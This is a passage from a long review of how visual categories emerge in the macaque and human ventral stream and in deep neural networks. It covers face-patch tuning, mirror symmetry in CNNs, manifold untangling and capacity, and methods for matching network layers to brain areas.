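The mirror symmetry in AL was a surprise. Of 215 AL cells, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to a frontal face, and these cells' response to the opposite profile averaged 92% of their response to the preferred one. When the researchers tested 57 AL cells with a computer-generated head that rotated at random in three dimensions, 43 had two separate response peaks at mirror-image positions.

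In AM, the response to person 7 in left profile was more like the response to person 7 looking up than like the response to person 12 in left profile. The monkeys had never met any of these people, so whatever links the views of a face in AM must also work for new faces.

Freiwald and Tsao proposed a model of the whole sequence. In it, cells that each prefer one person at one view send their output to cells that add up mirror-image views of that person. Other cells at this second level combine the straight, upward and downward views. A third level then adds up all the views, and inhibition between cells keeps the responses selective. The model's predicted tables resemble the recorded ones, but this is encouraging rather than strong evidence, because different wiring could produce the same tables. A better test would be to silence AL and check whether AM loses its tolerance for changes of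 view.

The latencies support a chain from the middle patches to AL and then to AM. AM started responding 20 milliseconds after AL. If AM got its main input directly from the middle patches, the two should have started at about the same time, although electrical stimulation of the middle patches does activate both. Issa and DiCarlo measured latencies that were much closer together, at 74 milliseconds in PL, 79 in ML and 80 in AL and AM combined. They recorded groups of neurons instead of single cells, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the one millisecond between ML and the combined AL and AM recordings leaves little time for a relay.

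Other results also complicate the sequence in the table. At 87 of 109 sites in ML, the preferred region was again around the eye, so the step from face parts in PL to whole faces in ML is partly a matter of degree. In AL and AM, view-tolerant selectivity for identity kept growing after the average response peaked, which a single forward pass doesn't explain. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit revealed by fMRI*, a study of the effects of inactivating patches, reports that the network also has a parallel organization. MF and AF are more sensitive to facial expression, and ML and AL to head orientation. This difference disappears when researchers combine ML with MF.

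### How networks come to treat left and right profiles alike

The response of a cell that fires equally to the left and right profiles of a face doesn't indicate which way the head is facing, but it still can't be used to recognize the person from the front. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the same intermediate stage in AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

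They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects from nine angles between left and right profile. For each object and layer, they tabulated how much the responses to each pair of views differed, flipped the table left to right, and correlated it with the original. The result is near 1 if the layer distinguishes views but not mirror images, and near 0 if it ignores the view altogether. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, it stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. (Cars and boats scored high from the first layer because their fronts roughly mirror their backs.)

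The jump requires two steps. First, training makes the convolutional layers reflection-equivariant, so a mirrored picture produces a mirrored map of activity in each channel. Then the fully connected layer pools over positions and discards the difference between a map and its mirror image. In the invented example below, one channel detects a nose in profile, pointing either way, and another detects a pair of eyes. Each channel has four positions from left to right, and pooling averages the activity across them.

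| View | Nose channel | Average | Eye-pair channel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Front | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1 |
| Right profile | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

After pooling, both profiles give (1, 0) and the front view gives (0, 1), which is the pattern in AL. If the nose channel detected only noses that point left, the right profile would give 0 everywhere and pooling could not make the two profiles match. In symbols, let $g$ be the reflection, $f$ the convolutional layers and $h$ the pooling. Equivariance means that $f(g(x)) = g(f(x))$, and pooling gives the same result for a map and its reflection, so

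$$h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))$$

Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the learned weights of the first fully connected layer with plain averaging, and the mirror symmetry hardly changed.

To find out which kind of training produces equivariance, the researchers trained one small architecture on four sets of labeled images. Training on photographs of animals and vehicles, which look much the same when mirrored, produced mirror-symmetric tuning for faces even though the set contained no human faces. Training on photographs of house numbers, most of which are asymmetric digits, did not produce this tuning. The researchers then mirrored half of the digits. The tuning appeared when a mirrored 7 was still labeled as a 7, but stayed weak when each kind of mirrored digit had its own new label. These last two networks were trained on exactly the same images, so the labels must have made the difference.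 A network trained to ignore reflection when classifying digits also ignores it for faces.

This is good evidence about convolutional networks, and it suggests a plausible explanation for AL's tuning, because monkeys also live among objects that are symmetric and mostly upright. But *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* cites researchers who think low-level image properties could produce apparent mirror symmetry in brain data. Farzmahdi and colleagues could rule out brightness and contrast only for their own stimuli, in which they had equalized both. They also point to models that get from single views to view-tolerant identity without a mirror-symmetric stage, so the stage isn't logically necessary. They predict that IT regions at AL's level that process other objects will have the same tuning.

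### AM matches the upper layers, but ML matches none

Farzmahdi and colleagues compared AlexNet with the recordings from 2010 and found that each face patch roughly matched its own layer, as one might expect if networks and face patches share the sequence from single views to mirror-image pairs to identity. The middle patches were most similar to the last convolutional layers, AL was most similar to the first fully connected layer, and AM was most similar to the fully connected layers generally.

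In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) set a harder test that required a layer to match a face patch on several properties at once. They trained a version of AlexNet to tell 2,622 people apart, picked out the face-selective units in each of its seven layers, and repeated four published monkey experiments on those units.

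AM did well. The top layer's table of correlations between pictures correlated with AM's at 0.53. Its units, like AM cells, preferred differences in a face's surface appearance to differences in its shape, with an average of −0.27 on an index where AM cells score −0.19 and ML cells score +0.29. The tuning that its units showed for frontal faces also carried over partly to profiles, with a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.31 in AM and 0.08 in the bottom layer. For ML, the best layer depended on the property:

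| Property of ML cells | Best-matching layers |
|---|---|
| Similarity of pictures across views and people | 3 to 5 |
| Tolerance for changes of size | 7 |
| Preference for shape over surface appearance | 1 |
| Tuning to the geometry of cartoon faces | 1 to 3 |
| Preference for which face parts are darker | None above chance |

The last mismatch is that ML cells were mostly sensitive to contrasts involving the eyes or nose, while units in the network were sensitive to the forehead, which was simply the largest region in those stimuli. Networks with more or fewer layers or filters gave the same overall result.

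A match on one property is weak evidence that a layer and a patch are the same stage, but a clear mismatch is strong evidence that they are not. By that standard, networks and face patches both become more tolerant to changes in view and reach roughly similar end points, but their intermediate representations probably differ. Raman and Hosoya suggest that networks make little use of shape because they can classify faces without it, while the monkey uses its face patches for more than classification. They also suggest that the four experiments may have sampled different groups of cells in ML, in which case one patch could correspond to several layers.

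Even the match for AL depends on the network. In the face-trained network, AL's table correlated at 0.51 with layers 3 and 5 and at only 0.36 with layer 7, and mirror symmetry appeared for full profiles but not for half profiles. This doesn't fit well with AL's peak at the first fully connected layer (layer 6) of the ordinary AlexNet. So it seems premature to treat any layer as the network's AL. (Matching layers to areas in general raises further problems.)

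### The code changes after about 100 milliseconds

All these comparisons assume that a face cell's activity has one meaning. In the standard account, which Chang and Tsao developed in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), a face is a point in a space of features, and each cell measures how far along one direction it lies. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write this as

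$$r = c \cdot f + c_0$$

Here $r$ is the cell's response, $f$ lists the features of the face, $c$ is the cell's preferred axis and $c_0$ is a constant.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested whether one axis is enough to describe a cell's responses to both faces and objects. They recorded from ML and AM in three macaques while the animals viewed more than a thousand human faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. They got features for both kinds of picture by passing the images through AlexNet and reducing the 4,096 outputs of its first fully connected layer to the 60 dimensions that varied most. For each cell, they then fitted one axis to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces. If a cell has a single axis, the two fitted axes should be about the same.

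In responses averaged from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared, a cell's face axis and object axis were almost unrelated. Across 151 ML cells from one monkey, the object axes mostly pointed toward the part of the space where faces lie. The face axes pointed in all directions, and a cell's face axis couldn't predict any of its responses to objects.

Analyzing the responses in shorter windows of 20 milliseconds showed why. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the face and object axes matched. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds, and 62% of the ML cells clearly reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions. The object axes did not change. Suppose $x$ is a picture's position along one of those dimensions, and a cell fires at a rate of $10 + 2x$ at first and $10 - 2x$ later. Two faces at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ produce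 rates of 12 and 16 at first, then 8 and 4, so the cell's preference switches from the second face to the first. For objects, the rate would remain $10 + 2x$ throughout.

The cells also gained tuning to new features, such as the distance between the eyes. Describing 90% of the variation in the population's responses to faces took 79 dimensions before the switch and 91 after it. When Shi and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from early activity and applied it to late activity, or the reverse, it failed completely. The early and late activity came from the same cells, so this failure shows that the format changed. The failed transfer of orientation decoders from V1 to V4 didn't show this, because it compared different cells.

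Faces could be identified better from late activity than from early activity when enough cells were used, but early activity was better with only a few cells, perhaps because it concentrates on the few dimensions along which faces differ most. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face and then distinguish it from other faces.

They tested several duller explanations:

- An axis fitted to objects might extrapolate badly to faces. But face-selective units in AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction, gave correlated face and object axes in the same analysis.
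- Any strong response might trigger the switch. But the 100 most effective objects drove the cells 1.29 times as strongly as the 100 least effective faces, and only the faces triggered it.
- Weak responses might arrive late and outlast the strong ones, which would look like a reversal. But the reversal also appeared when the analysis included only the faces that had driven each cell most strongly early on.
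- The monkeys might have expected a face. But mixing faces and objects at random gave the same result as showing them in separate blocks.

The cause of the switch is less certain. Shi and colleagues favor local circuits, partly because the switch came later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM can't have started it in ML. They also found that a simulated network with connections among its own units could learn to reverse its responses. But input from some other region remains possible, and Tsao told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026) that the team doesn't have "clinching evidence".

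For anyone who wants to follow a concept across depth, this means that naming the area isn't enough. High activity in an ML cell at 90 milliseconds is evidence that the picture looks like a face, while at 130 milliseconds the same activity says more about whose face it is. An average over both periods mixes two codes, which may be part of the reason that no single layer of a network matched ML. An ordinary feedforward network computes each layer once per image and has nothing that corresponds to the second code. (What V4 passes to IT also depends on the moment.)

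### Do face cells use a face-specific code?

The domain-general view holds that face cells do the same thing as other IT cells, but their axes happen to point toward faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around the face patches, and found that a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Color and simple shape properties such as roundness didn't account for the relationship. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* that face neurons also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes, which would be odd if they represented "face" as a category.

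On the domain-specific view, the brain first decides whether something is a face and then applies special processing to it. People distinguish facial features much better in an upright face than in isolation, and stimulating a monkey's face patches distorts its perception of faces but not of other objects. *Why The Brain Separates Face Recognition From Object Recognition* adds the computational argument that turning a head changes its image differently than turning an object of another class does, so experience with chairs helps little in predicting a person's profile from a front view.

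Reflection, by contrast, works the same way for every image, which may explain why networks trained on house numbers could learn to ignore it. Raman and Hosoya's results fit this distinction. Networks trained on general photographs or flowers resembled the face patches in several ways, but their tuning carried over noticeably less well from one view of a face to another than that of face-trained networks.

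The switch makes much of the evidence on both sides compatible. The domain-general view is right about the first 100 milliseconds, and about objects at all times. It makes sense that a cell's responses to objects predict how much it prefers faces to other things, since the object axes point toward faces. After the switch, however, the object axis no longer predicts which faces the cell prefers to other faces. The domain-specific view is right about this later response to faces, although the same cells carry out detection and then detailed processing, rather than separate stages doing each.

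The switching mechanism may be general and most pronounced for faces, because many IT neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the stimuli they preferred, though less strongly and consistently. The psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort told The Transmitter that the switch might reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience rather than a move from detection to discrimination. The team plans to show monkeys ambiguous pictures and have them report what they see. Tsao predicts that the code will switch whenever the viewer sees a face, even in a piece of burnt toast.

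## Object categories become easier to separate from V4 to IT and across network layers

Any object can produce endlessly many images, depending on its position, distance, lighting and background, and a visual system has to recognize the same object in all of them. Recognizing a face from both the side and the front is one example. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) proposed a geometric account of how the ventral stream does this, and much of the later work on how categories emerge in brains and networks uses the paper's terms.

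### Object manifolds

About a million ganglion cells carry signals from the retina, so their response to one glimpse of a face is a point in a space with about a million axes, one per cell. If the face turns slightly, the point moves slightly, so all the images the face could produce form a continuous curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold.

A neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold divides this space with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Recognition is easy if one such boundary can separate an object's whole manifold from everything else. In the retina this is impossible, because the manifolds of two faces curve around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper. The manifolds don't touch, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is there, but later stages have to untangle it.

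The invented example below shows the problem using only two units. Here $x$ and $y$ are the units' activities, measured from their averages, for five views of objects A and B. The next stage keeps $x$ and replaces $y$ with $v = y - |x|$.

| View | A: (x, y) | B: (x, y) | A at the next stage: (x, v) | B at the next stage: (x, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | (−2, 2) | (−2, 3) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 1) |
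| Left | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Front | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Right | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Far right | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

At first each object traces a V, with B's V just above A's. The front view of B lies halfway between the left and right views of A, so any straight line that has those two views of A on one side has B's front view on that side too. At the next stage both curves are flat, and the line $v = 0.5$ separates them. A network can easily flatten the curves, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

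The second stage still carries $x$, so a decoder can also read the view. DiCarlo and Cox think that IT flattens manifolds in this way. The textbook IT neuron, which responds equally to its object in every position and pose, would instead correspond to keeping only $v$. That would collapse each manifold to a point and discard the view. Real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in position and pose. This fits the finding that both become easier to decode toward IT, though it looks like a defect by the textbook standard.

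The evidence in 2007 was suggestive. Linear decoders worked on about 200 IT neurons and failed on 200 simulated V1 neurons, and more flexible decoders did hardly any better than linear ones on IT. But V1 neurons have tiny receptive fields, so 200 of them cover much less of a picture than 200 IT neurons do. DiCarlo and Cox also illustrated the flattened manifolds with simulated IT neurons that they had designed to be tolerant, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how to compute such responses from real images.

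Three mechanisms might help the ventral stream separate object categories. Each area might flatten only the variation within small patches of the image, and many of these local steps could add up to global flattening. V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells, and spreading the data over more dimensions makes it easier to separate categories with flat boundaries. The system might also use timing to learn which changes to ignore, because two images in quick succession usually show the same object.

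### Selectivity and tolerance grow together

A fairer test compares neighboring areas whose neurons are equally informative to begin with. *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2010) compared populations of neurons in V4 and IT. It measured how well each population's activity could discriminate among natural images, and then among scrambled versions that kept many of the images' statistics but broke up the arrangement of their parts.

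V4 and IT encoded the natural images about equally well, but scrambling the images impaired encoding much more in IT. This suggests that IT neurons depend more on conjunctions (particular features in a particular arrangement), which scrambling destroys. If the IT recordings had just been noisier, IT should have encoded the intact images worse too. In both areas, neurons with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to scrambling, so the number of features a neuron combines may depend on how much of the image its receptive field covers.

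IT was also better than V4 at discriminating objects across changes in position, size and background. Part of this advantage came from individual neurons whose responses varied less with such changes, for instance because their receptive fields were larger. The rest came from neurons keeping the same order of preference among objects. Suppose a neuron fires at 30, 20 and 10 spikes per second to a car, a chair and a shoe on the left of the screen, and at 15, 10 and 5 on the right. Its rates halve but their order stays the same, so a population of such neurons can support the same decision in both places.

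*Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance* (2012), by the same two researchers, reports that neurons in both V4 and IT that responded to fewer images tended to be more selective for conjunctions and less tolerant. One might expect this trade-off, since a neuron that responds only to an exact arrangement should lose its response when something changes. The researchers concluded that each stage builds the two properties in balance. However, *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports that more selective IT neurons are also more tolerant. That study defines tolerance as keeping the same preferences among shapes, so the disagreement may come partly from the choice of measure.

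### Manifold capacity

Decoding accuracy shows that one stage is less tangled than another, but not how the shape of the manifolds changed. Manifold capacity theory, which grew out of statistical physics, relates the shape of the manifolds to how easily they can be separated. Suppose a layer has $N$ neurons and represents $P$ objects, and a researcher assigns each object at random to one of two groups. As $P$ increases, there is an abrupt change from a flat boundary almost always being able to separate the groups to almost never being able to. The capacity $\alpha$ is the ratio $P/N$ at which this change happens. It can reach 2 when every object produces a single point.

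Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, give the approximation

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

The radius $R$ is the spread of a manifold relative to its center's distance from the origin, and the dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the manifold spreads. They differ from an ordinary radius and dimension because they depend only on the points that constrain the boundary. The center correlation is high when the centers of different manifolds cluster together.

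For a layer of 1,000 neurons with $R = 1$ and $D = 20$, the capacity is $2/20 = 0.1$, enough for about 100 objects. Halving the radius raises the capacity to $(1 + 4)/20 = 0.25$, enough for about 250 objects. Keeping the radius at 1 and reducing the dimension to 8 also gives 0.25. Two layers can therefore have the same capacity but different radii and dimensions, and a decoder's accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

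Kuoch and colleagues applied these measures to ten versions of ResNet-50. Three had learned from labeled photographs, and seven were self-supervised, meaning they had learned without category labels, for example by giving similar responses to two altered copies of one picture. The test images came from the 64-object set that Hong and colleagues used in 2016 to study position and size. From layer to layer, the radius and dimension fell while the capacity and center correlation rose. Clustered centers should make objects harder to tell apart, so the drop in radius and dimension must have outweighed that effect.

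In recordings from macaques that viewed the same images, all four measures changed in the same direction from V4 to IT as they did across the network layers. This is encouraging, but with two brain areas there is only one step to compare. The four matches are also not independent, because radius and dimension largely determine capacity.

Manifolds shrank more in the supervised networks than in the self-supervised ones, and IT was closer to the self-supervised networks. Kuoch and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the brain learns without labels. The supervised networks were also more accurate on ImageNet (76% to 79%, compared with 64% to 75%), so some of the difference could reflect accuracy rather than the kind of training.

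Larger manifolds may have an advantage if they are aligned. In the self-supervised networks, the manifolds of different categories were more nearly parallel, so making a bear larger and making an apple larger, for example, would change the activity in similar ways. A linear readout of a property such as size, fitted around one object, worked better on another when their manifolds were better aligned. Ordinary RSA, which compared the responses to individual images, gave the two kinds of network similar scores against the brain. Comparing the positions and orientations of whole manifolds distinguished them, again in favor of the self-supervised networks.

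Muratore and colleagues analyzed recordings from an earlier experiment, in which anesthetized rats saw ten objects in 38 views each. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the responses, which is the number of variables needed to describe all 380 points together. Across four areas of the rat's counterpart to the ventral stream, this dimension rose from the first area to the third and then fell. Networks show a similar rise and fall. The early rise fits DiCarlo and Cox's idea of spreading the data out first. It is also compatible with a falling $D$, because $D$ describes the manifolds of single objects.

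### Shape against category in human cortex

In ordinary photographs, animals share shapes as well as a category, so a stage that seems to separate categories may only be separating outlines. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used two sets of images in which shape and category varied independently. Set A had 32 pictures, half of animals and half of other things, with elongated and rounded shapes in both halves. Set B had 54 pictures, with six categories crossed with nine outlines. A classifier that used simple image statistics could predict the shape but did worse than chance on the category.

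Volunteers arranged the pictures by shape similarity and again by category similarity. The researchers then used RSA to compare these judgments with fMRI responses in V1 and in the ventral temporal cortex, the human counterpart of IT, and with the layers of four convolutional networks. The paper reports the brain correlations as percentages. From V1 to the ventral temporal cortex, the correlation with shape in Set A fell from 18% to 10%, while the correlation with category rose from −6% to 40%.

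| Comparison | V1 | Anterior ventral temporal cortex | Last layer of the four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, shape | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Set A, category | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Set B, shape | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Set B, category | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

The direction of change is the same in both sets, but category clearly overtakes shape only in Set A. In Set B, the difference between 0.06 and 0.04 was not significant. Part of the gap between the sets comes from their design, because dividing objects into two groups tends to produce higher correlations than dividing them into six.

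"Shape" also means something different in each set. In Set A it is a general proportion, long or round, while in Set B it is closer to the exact area the object covers on the retina. The general proportion was better preserved toward the front of the ventral stream, which would make sense if later areas represent shape more abstractly. A decoder might still recover the exact outline there, despite the low RSA score.

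In all four networks, the match to category was strongest at the last layer, as the untangling hypothesis predicts. It stayed near or below the significance threshold through most of the layers and rose only in the last few. Muratore and colleagues similarly found that information about object identity emerged abruptly in the late layers of VGG-16. Even at the last layer, three of the four networks still matched shape better than category on Set A.

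### Tolerance to size and position comes before tolerance to rotation

If later stages flatten manifolds step by step, some kinds of variation might take longer to flatten than others. A fair comparison needs changes of similar size, because a tiny shift in position is easier to tolerate than a half turn. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) matched the changes by their total effect on pixel values. For each of ten objects, they rotated the object in depth by 30 or 75 degrees (a change of view), then found the change in size, the shift in position and the rotation within the picture plane that each altered the pixels by the same amount.

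They recorded 127 IT neurons in two monkeys, trained a linear decoder to identify the objects in their original form, and tested it on the altered images. After small changes, decoding worked well for all four kinds of change, though somewhat less well for view. After large changes, it worked clearly better for size and position than for rotation and view. The table gives the accuracy after large changes for three groups of four objects, and when decoding peaked. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

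| Objects | Size | Position | Rotation | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | 52%, 120 ms | 55%, 140 ms | 49%, 160 ms | 32%, 180 ms |
| Cars | 43%, 120 ms | 43%, 120 ms | 32%, 100 ms | 29%, 140 ms |
| Dissimilar objects | 82%, 100 ms | 66%, 100 ms | 50%, 120 ms | 43%, 160 ms |

Tolerance to changes of view seems to take longest to emerge, but the order for size, position and rotation is tentative. Ratan Murty and Arun describe a fixed sequence of size first, then position, then rotation and view. View came last in all three object groups, but only animals followed the full sequence, and for cars rotation peaked first. Many of the gaps between peaks were only one 20-millisecond time bin. When the researchers resampled the neurons, view peaked later than size 96% of the time but later than position only 84% of the time.

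Neurons that kept their preferences across positions also tended to keep them across rotations, with a correlation of 0.53. This counts against a simple design in which one group of IT neurons creates tolerance to position and passes its results to another group that creates tolerance to view.

Units in the VGG-16 layer that best matched IT also tolerated changes in size and position better than changes in rotation and view. Raw pixels, a model of V1 and the network's second layer did not show this pattern, so IT probably doesn't just inherit it from the input. But the network result only shows how strong the tolerances are within one layer, not the order in which they appear.

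Later activity in IT does not necessarily correspond to deeper layers of a network. DiCarlo and colleagues attribute quick recognition to a largely feedforward cascade. But Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that for many difficult images, IT activity supported the right answer only after 150 to 200 milliseconds. By then, the top layers of feedforward networks explained less than 20% of the variance in IT, compared with about 50% at the start of the response. The late tolerance to changes of view might therefore depend on signals that circulate within IT or return from other areas.

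### Untangling doesn't identify the earlier features

The untangling hypothesis predicts that objects are easier to separate in IT than in V4, so the opposite result would have refuted it. Supervised networks provide a weaker test, because a network that classifies with a final weighted sum can only succeed if its last layer makes the categories linearly separable. The evidence from monkeys and self-supervised networks is more informative, since nobody trained those systems to separate the experimenters' categories.

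The hypothesis doesn't explain how a category arises. In the two-unit example, the second stage computed $y - |x|$. It could instead have had five units, each responding only to one view of object B, and a later neuron could have added up their responses. This resembles the model that Freiwald and Tsao proposed for the face patches. Both designs separate the objects perfectly on the five views in the table, but on a new view at $x = 3$, the first would still work and the second would probably miss the object. A researcher who knows only that a plane separates the manifolds can't tell which design produced the category.

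DiCarlo and Cox reasonably reply that explaining recognition through single neurons is like "studying feathers to understand flight". If thousands of neurons contribute to each category and each one responds to a mixture of properties, even a long list of named units could leave out how the population works. Many different models can also fit the same single-neuron data, so the degree of untangling at each stage may be a better basis for comparing a model with the brain. Chung and Abbott add that geometry can distinguish populations that perform equally well. Geometry would help in the example, because five separate view detectors spread object B over more dimensions than a single straight line does.

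Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, apply this approach to how networks learn and set aside what the individual features are. A network can learn "lazily", by leaving its hidden layers almost unchanged and adjusting mainly the final readout, or "richly", by reshaping its hidden layers for the task. Test accuracy improves in both cases. When they varied a setting that moves a network between the two regimes, capacity in the last layer rose more with richer learning. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, capacity after one training step increases with the size of the step, and accuracy increases with capacity.

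Their experiments also show that a single capacity score can leave out a lot about a network's representations. Recurrent networks that started with different patterns of connections reached about the same capacity on standard decision tasks, but some ended with wide, low-dimensional manifolds and others with narrow, high-dimensional ones. In another experiment, networks learned ten categories of small photographs, and the researchers then trained a new linear readout on 100 other categories. Richer learning improved accuracy on the new categories up to a point. Beyond that, accuracy on them dropped sharply although the networks still did well on the original ten, so learning to separate one set of categories can evidently make others harder to separate.

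This is an advance on decoding accuracy, and a good argument against the view that an explanation has to name units. It tells us less about whether a later concept follows from earlier ones, because Chou and colleagues followed the last layer over the course of training rather than a concept from one layer to the next. Chung and Abbott also list the link between population geometry and the properties of individual neurons among the open problems. An experiment could begin to connect the geometry to earlier features by deleting one, such as stripes, and measuring which manifolds at the next stage grow or start to overlap. If the zebra manifold moved into the horse manifold while those of cars and chairs stayed put, we would start to see what the zebra category was made from.

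## Matching network layers to brain areas

Many comparisons of brains and neural networks start from the idea that their stages correspond, with early layers resembling V1 and V2 and late layers resembling IT. If the correspondence were strong, anyone who worked out how a network gets from detecting stripes to recognizing zebras could look for the same steps at the matching stages of the cortex. But "resembling" can mean several things, and the claim holds up much better for some meanings than for others.

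### How an encoding model works

The best-known evidence in humans comes from Güçlü and van Gerven, whose *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) appeared in a journal in 2015. They used fMRI recordings from one person who had viewed 1,870 grayscale photographs, and a convolutional network with eight layers, trained on ImageNet. Their tool was an encoding model, which predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus. (A decoder works in the other direction.) The procedure had four steps:

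1. Show the photographs to the network and record the activity of each layer. The largest layers give 147,968 numbers per photograph, and the last layer gives 1,000.
2. For each voxel and each layer, fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the voxel's responses to 1,750 of the photographs.
3. Choose a layer for each voxel. This involves splitting the 1,750 photographs into five parts, fitting on four parts, predicting the fifth, and rotating until every part has had its turn. The voxel goes to the layer with the smallest error.
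4. Refit the chosen layer on all 1,750 photographs and predict the responses to the other 120, which played no part in the earlier steps. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the voxel's accuracy.

If $y(x)$ is the voxel's response to photograph $x$ and $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the activity of layer $\ell$, the fitting step looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_x \big(y(x) - w\cdot\phi_\ell(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

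With 147,968 weights, a model could fit 1,750 responses perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. The second term reduces this risk by penalizing large weights, a method called ridge regression.

| Area | Average best layer (of 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

LOC, the lateral occipital complex, is an object-selective region that Güçlü and van Gerven place in posterior IT. The order matches the claim. But the model predicted only 13% of the 25,915 voxels better than chance, and the analysis excluded the rest. An accuracy of 0.30 means the prediction accounts for 9% of the variance in a voxel's responses, although some of the remaining variance is measurement noise that no model could predict.

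The averages also don't show how much voxels within an area differ, or how clearly each voxel matches one layer. An average of 3.0 could mean that every V4 voxel matched layer 3, or that half matched layer 1 and half matched layer 5. A voxel that layer 2 predicts only slightly better than layer 5 counts toward layer 2 just as much as a voxel that only layer 2 can predict.

Güçlü and van Gerven also argue that information travels mainly between neighboring areas, because voxels assigned to neighboring layers had the most closely related responses. This argument doesn't work, because they calculated the relationship from the predicted responses. Neighboring layers of a network compute similar things, so predictions made from them will be related whatever the brain does.

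Brain-Score made this kind of comparison a standard benchmark. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) describes a version that reduces a layer's activity to the 1,000 dimensions that vary most and fits a regression from these to the firing at each recording site. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing at the median site. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark then keeps only the best-matching layer for each brain area. A network whose layer 9 best predicted V4 and whose layer 6 best predicted IT could therefore score as well as one whose best-matching layers came in the expected order.

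### Putting brain activity into a network

A good prediction shows that a layer and a brain area share variance, meaning that some of their activity rises and falls together from image to image. It doesn't show that the shared part does the same job in both. Suppose a layer has two units. One follows the brightness of the picture and has a variance of 9. The other indicates whether there is an animal and has a variance of 1. Only the animal unit affects how the network classifies the picture. A brain area that carries only brightness would account for 90% of the layer's variance but couldn't replace the layer, while an area that carries only the animal signal could replace it despite accounting for 10%.

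Sexton and Love tested whether brain activity can replace a layer in VGG-16. They first fitted a linear map $W$ from an area's activity to the activity of layer $q$, using seven eighths of the images. For each remaining image, they passed the recorded brain activity $r$ through the map, inserted the result at layer $q$ and ran only the later layers, $g'_q$:

$$P = g'_q(W r)$$

The output $P$ gives a probability for every category, although the network never receives the picture. If V4 does what layer $q$ does, then V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should make the network output "car". This test is stricter than predicting activity, because an area can pass only if it carries the information that the later layers use.

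The researchers used two sets of human fMRI recordings, one with 1,916 photographs from 958 categories and one with 1,200 photographs from 150 categories. They also used recordings from V4 and IT in macaques viewing 3,200 pictures. The macaques' pictures didn't fit the network's categories, so for these the researchers measured how close the network's output came to the output that the picture itself produced.

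Activity from every brain area worked best when it was inserted at a late layer of the network, including V4 and IT in the monkey data and even V1 in the human data. But when Sexton and Love applied the Brain-Score regression to the same monkey recordings, they found the usual pattern, with V4 matching earlier layers and IT matching later ones. The recordings are therefore not unusual, and the two methods must be picking up different parts of the activity.

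They conclude that object recognition is not strictly hierarchical. On their account, most of the variance in an early area comes from the image, but IT also sends category information back to it, which makes the early area "late" in function. To test this, they checked whether past activity in one area improved predictions of the other area's activity beyond what its own past could do (a method called Granger causality). For raw firing, V4 predicted IT first. For how well each area could drive the network, IT predicted V4 first. (The timing of signals between V4 and IT has a literature of its own.)

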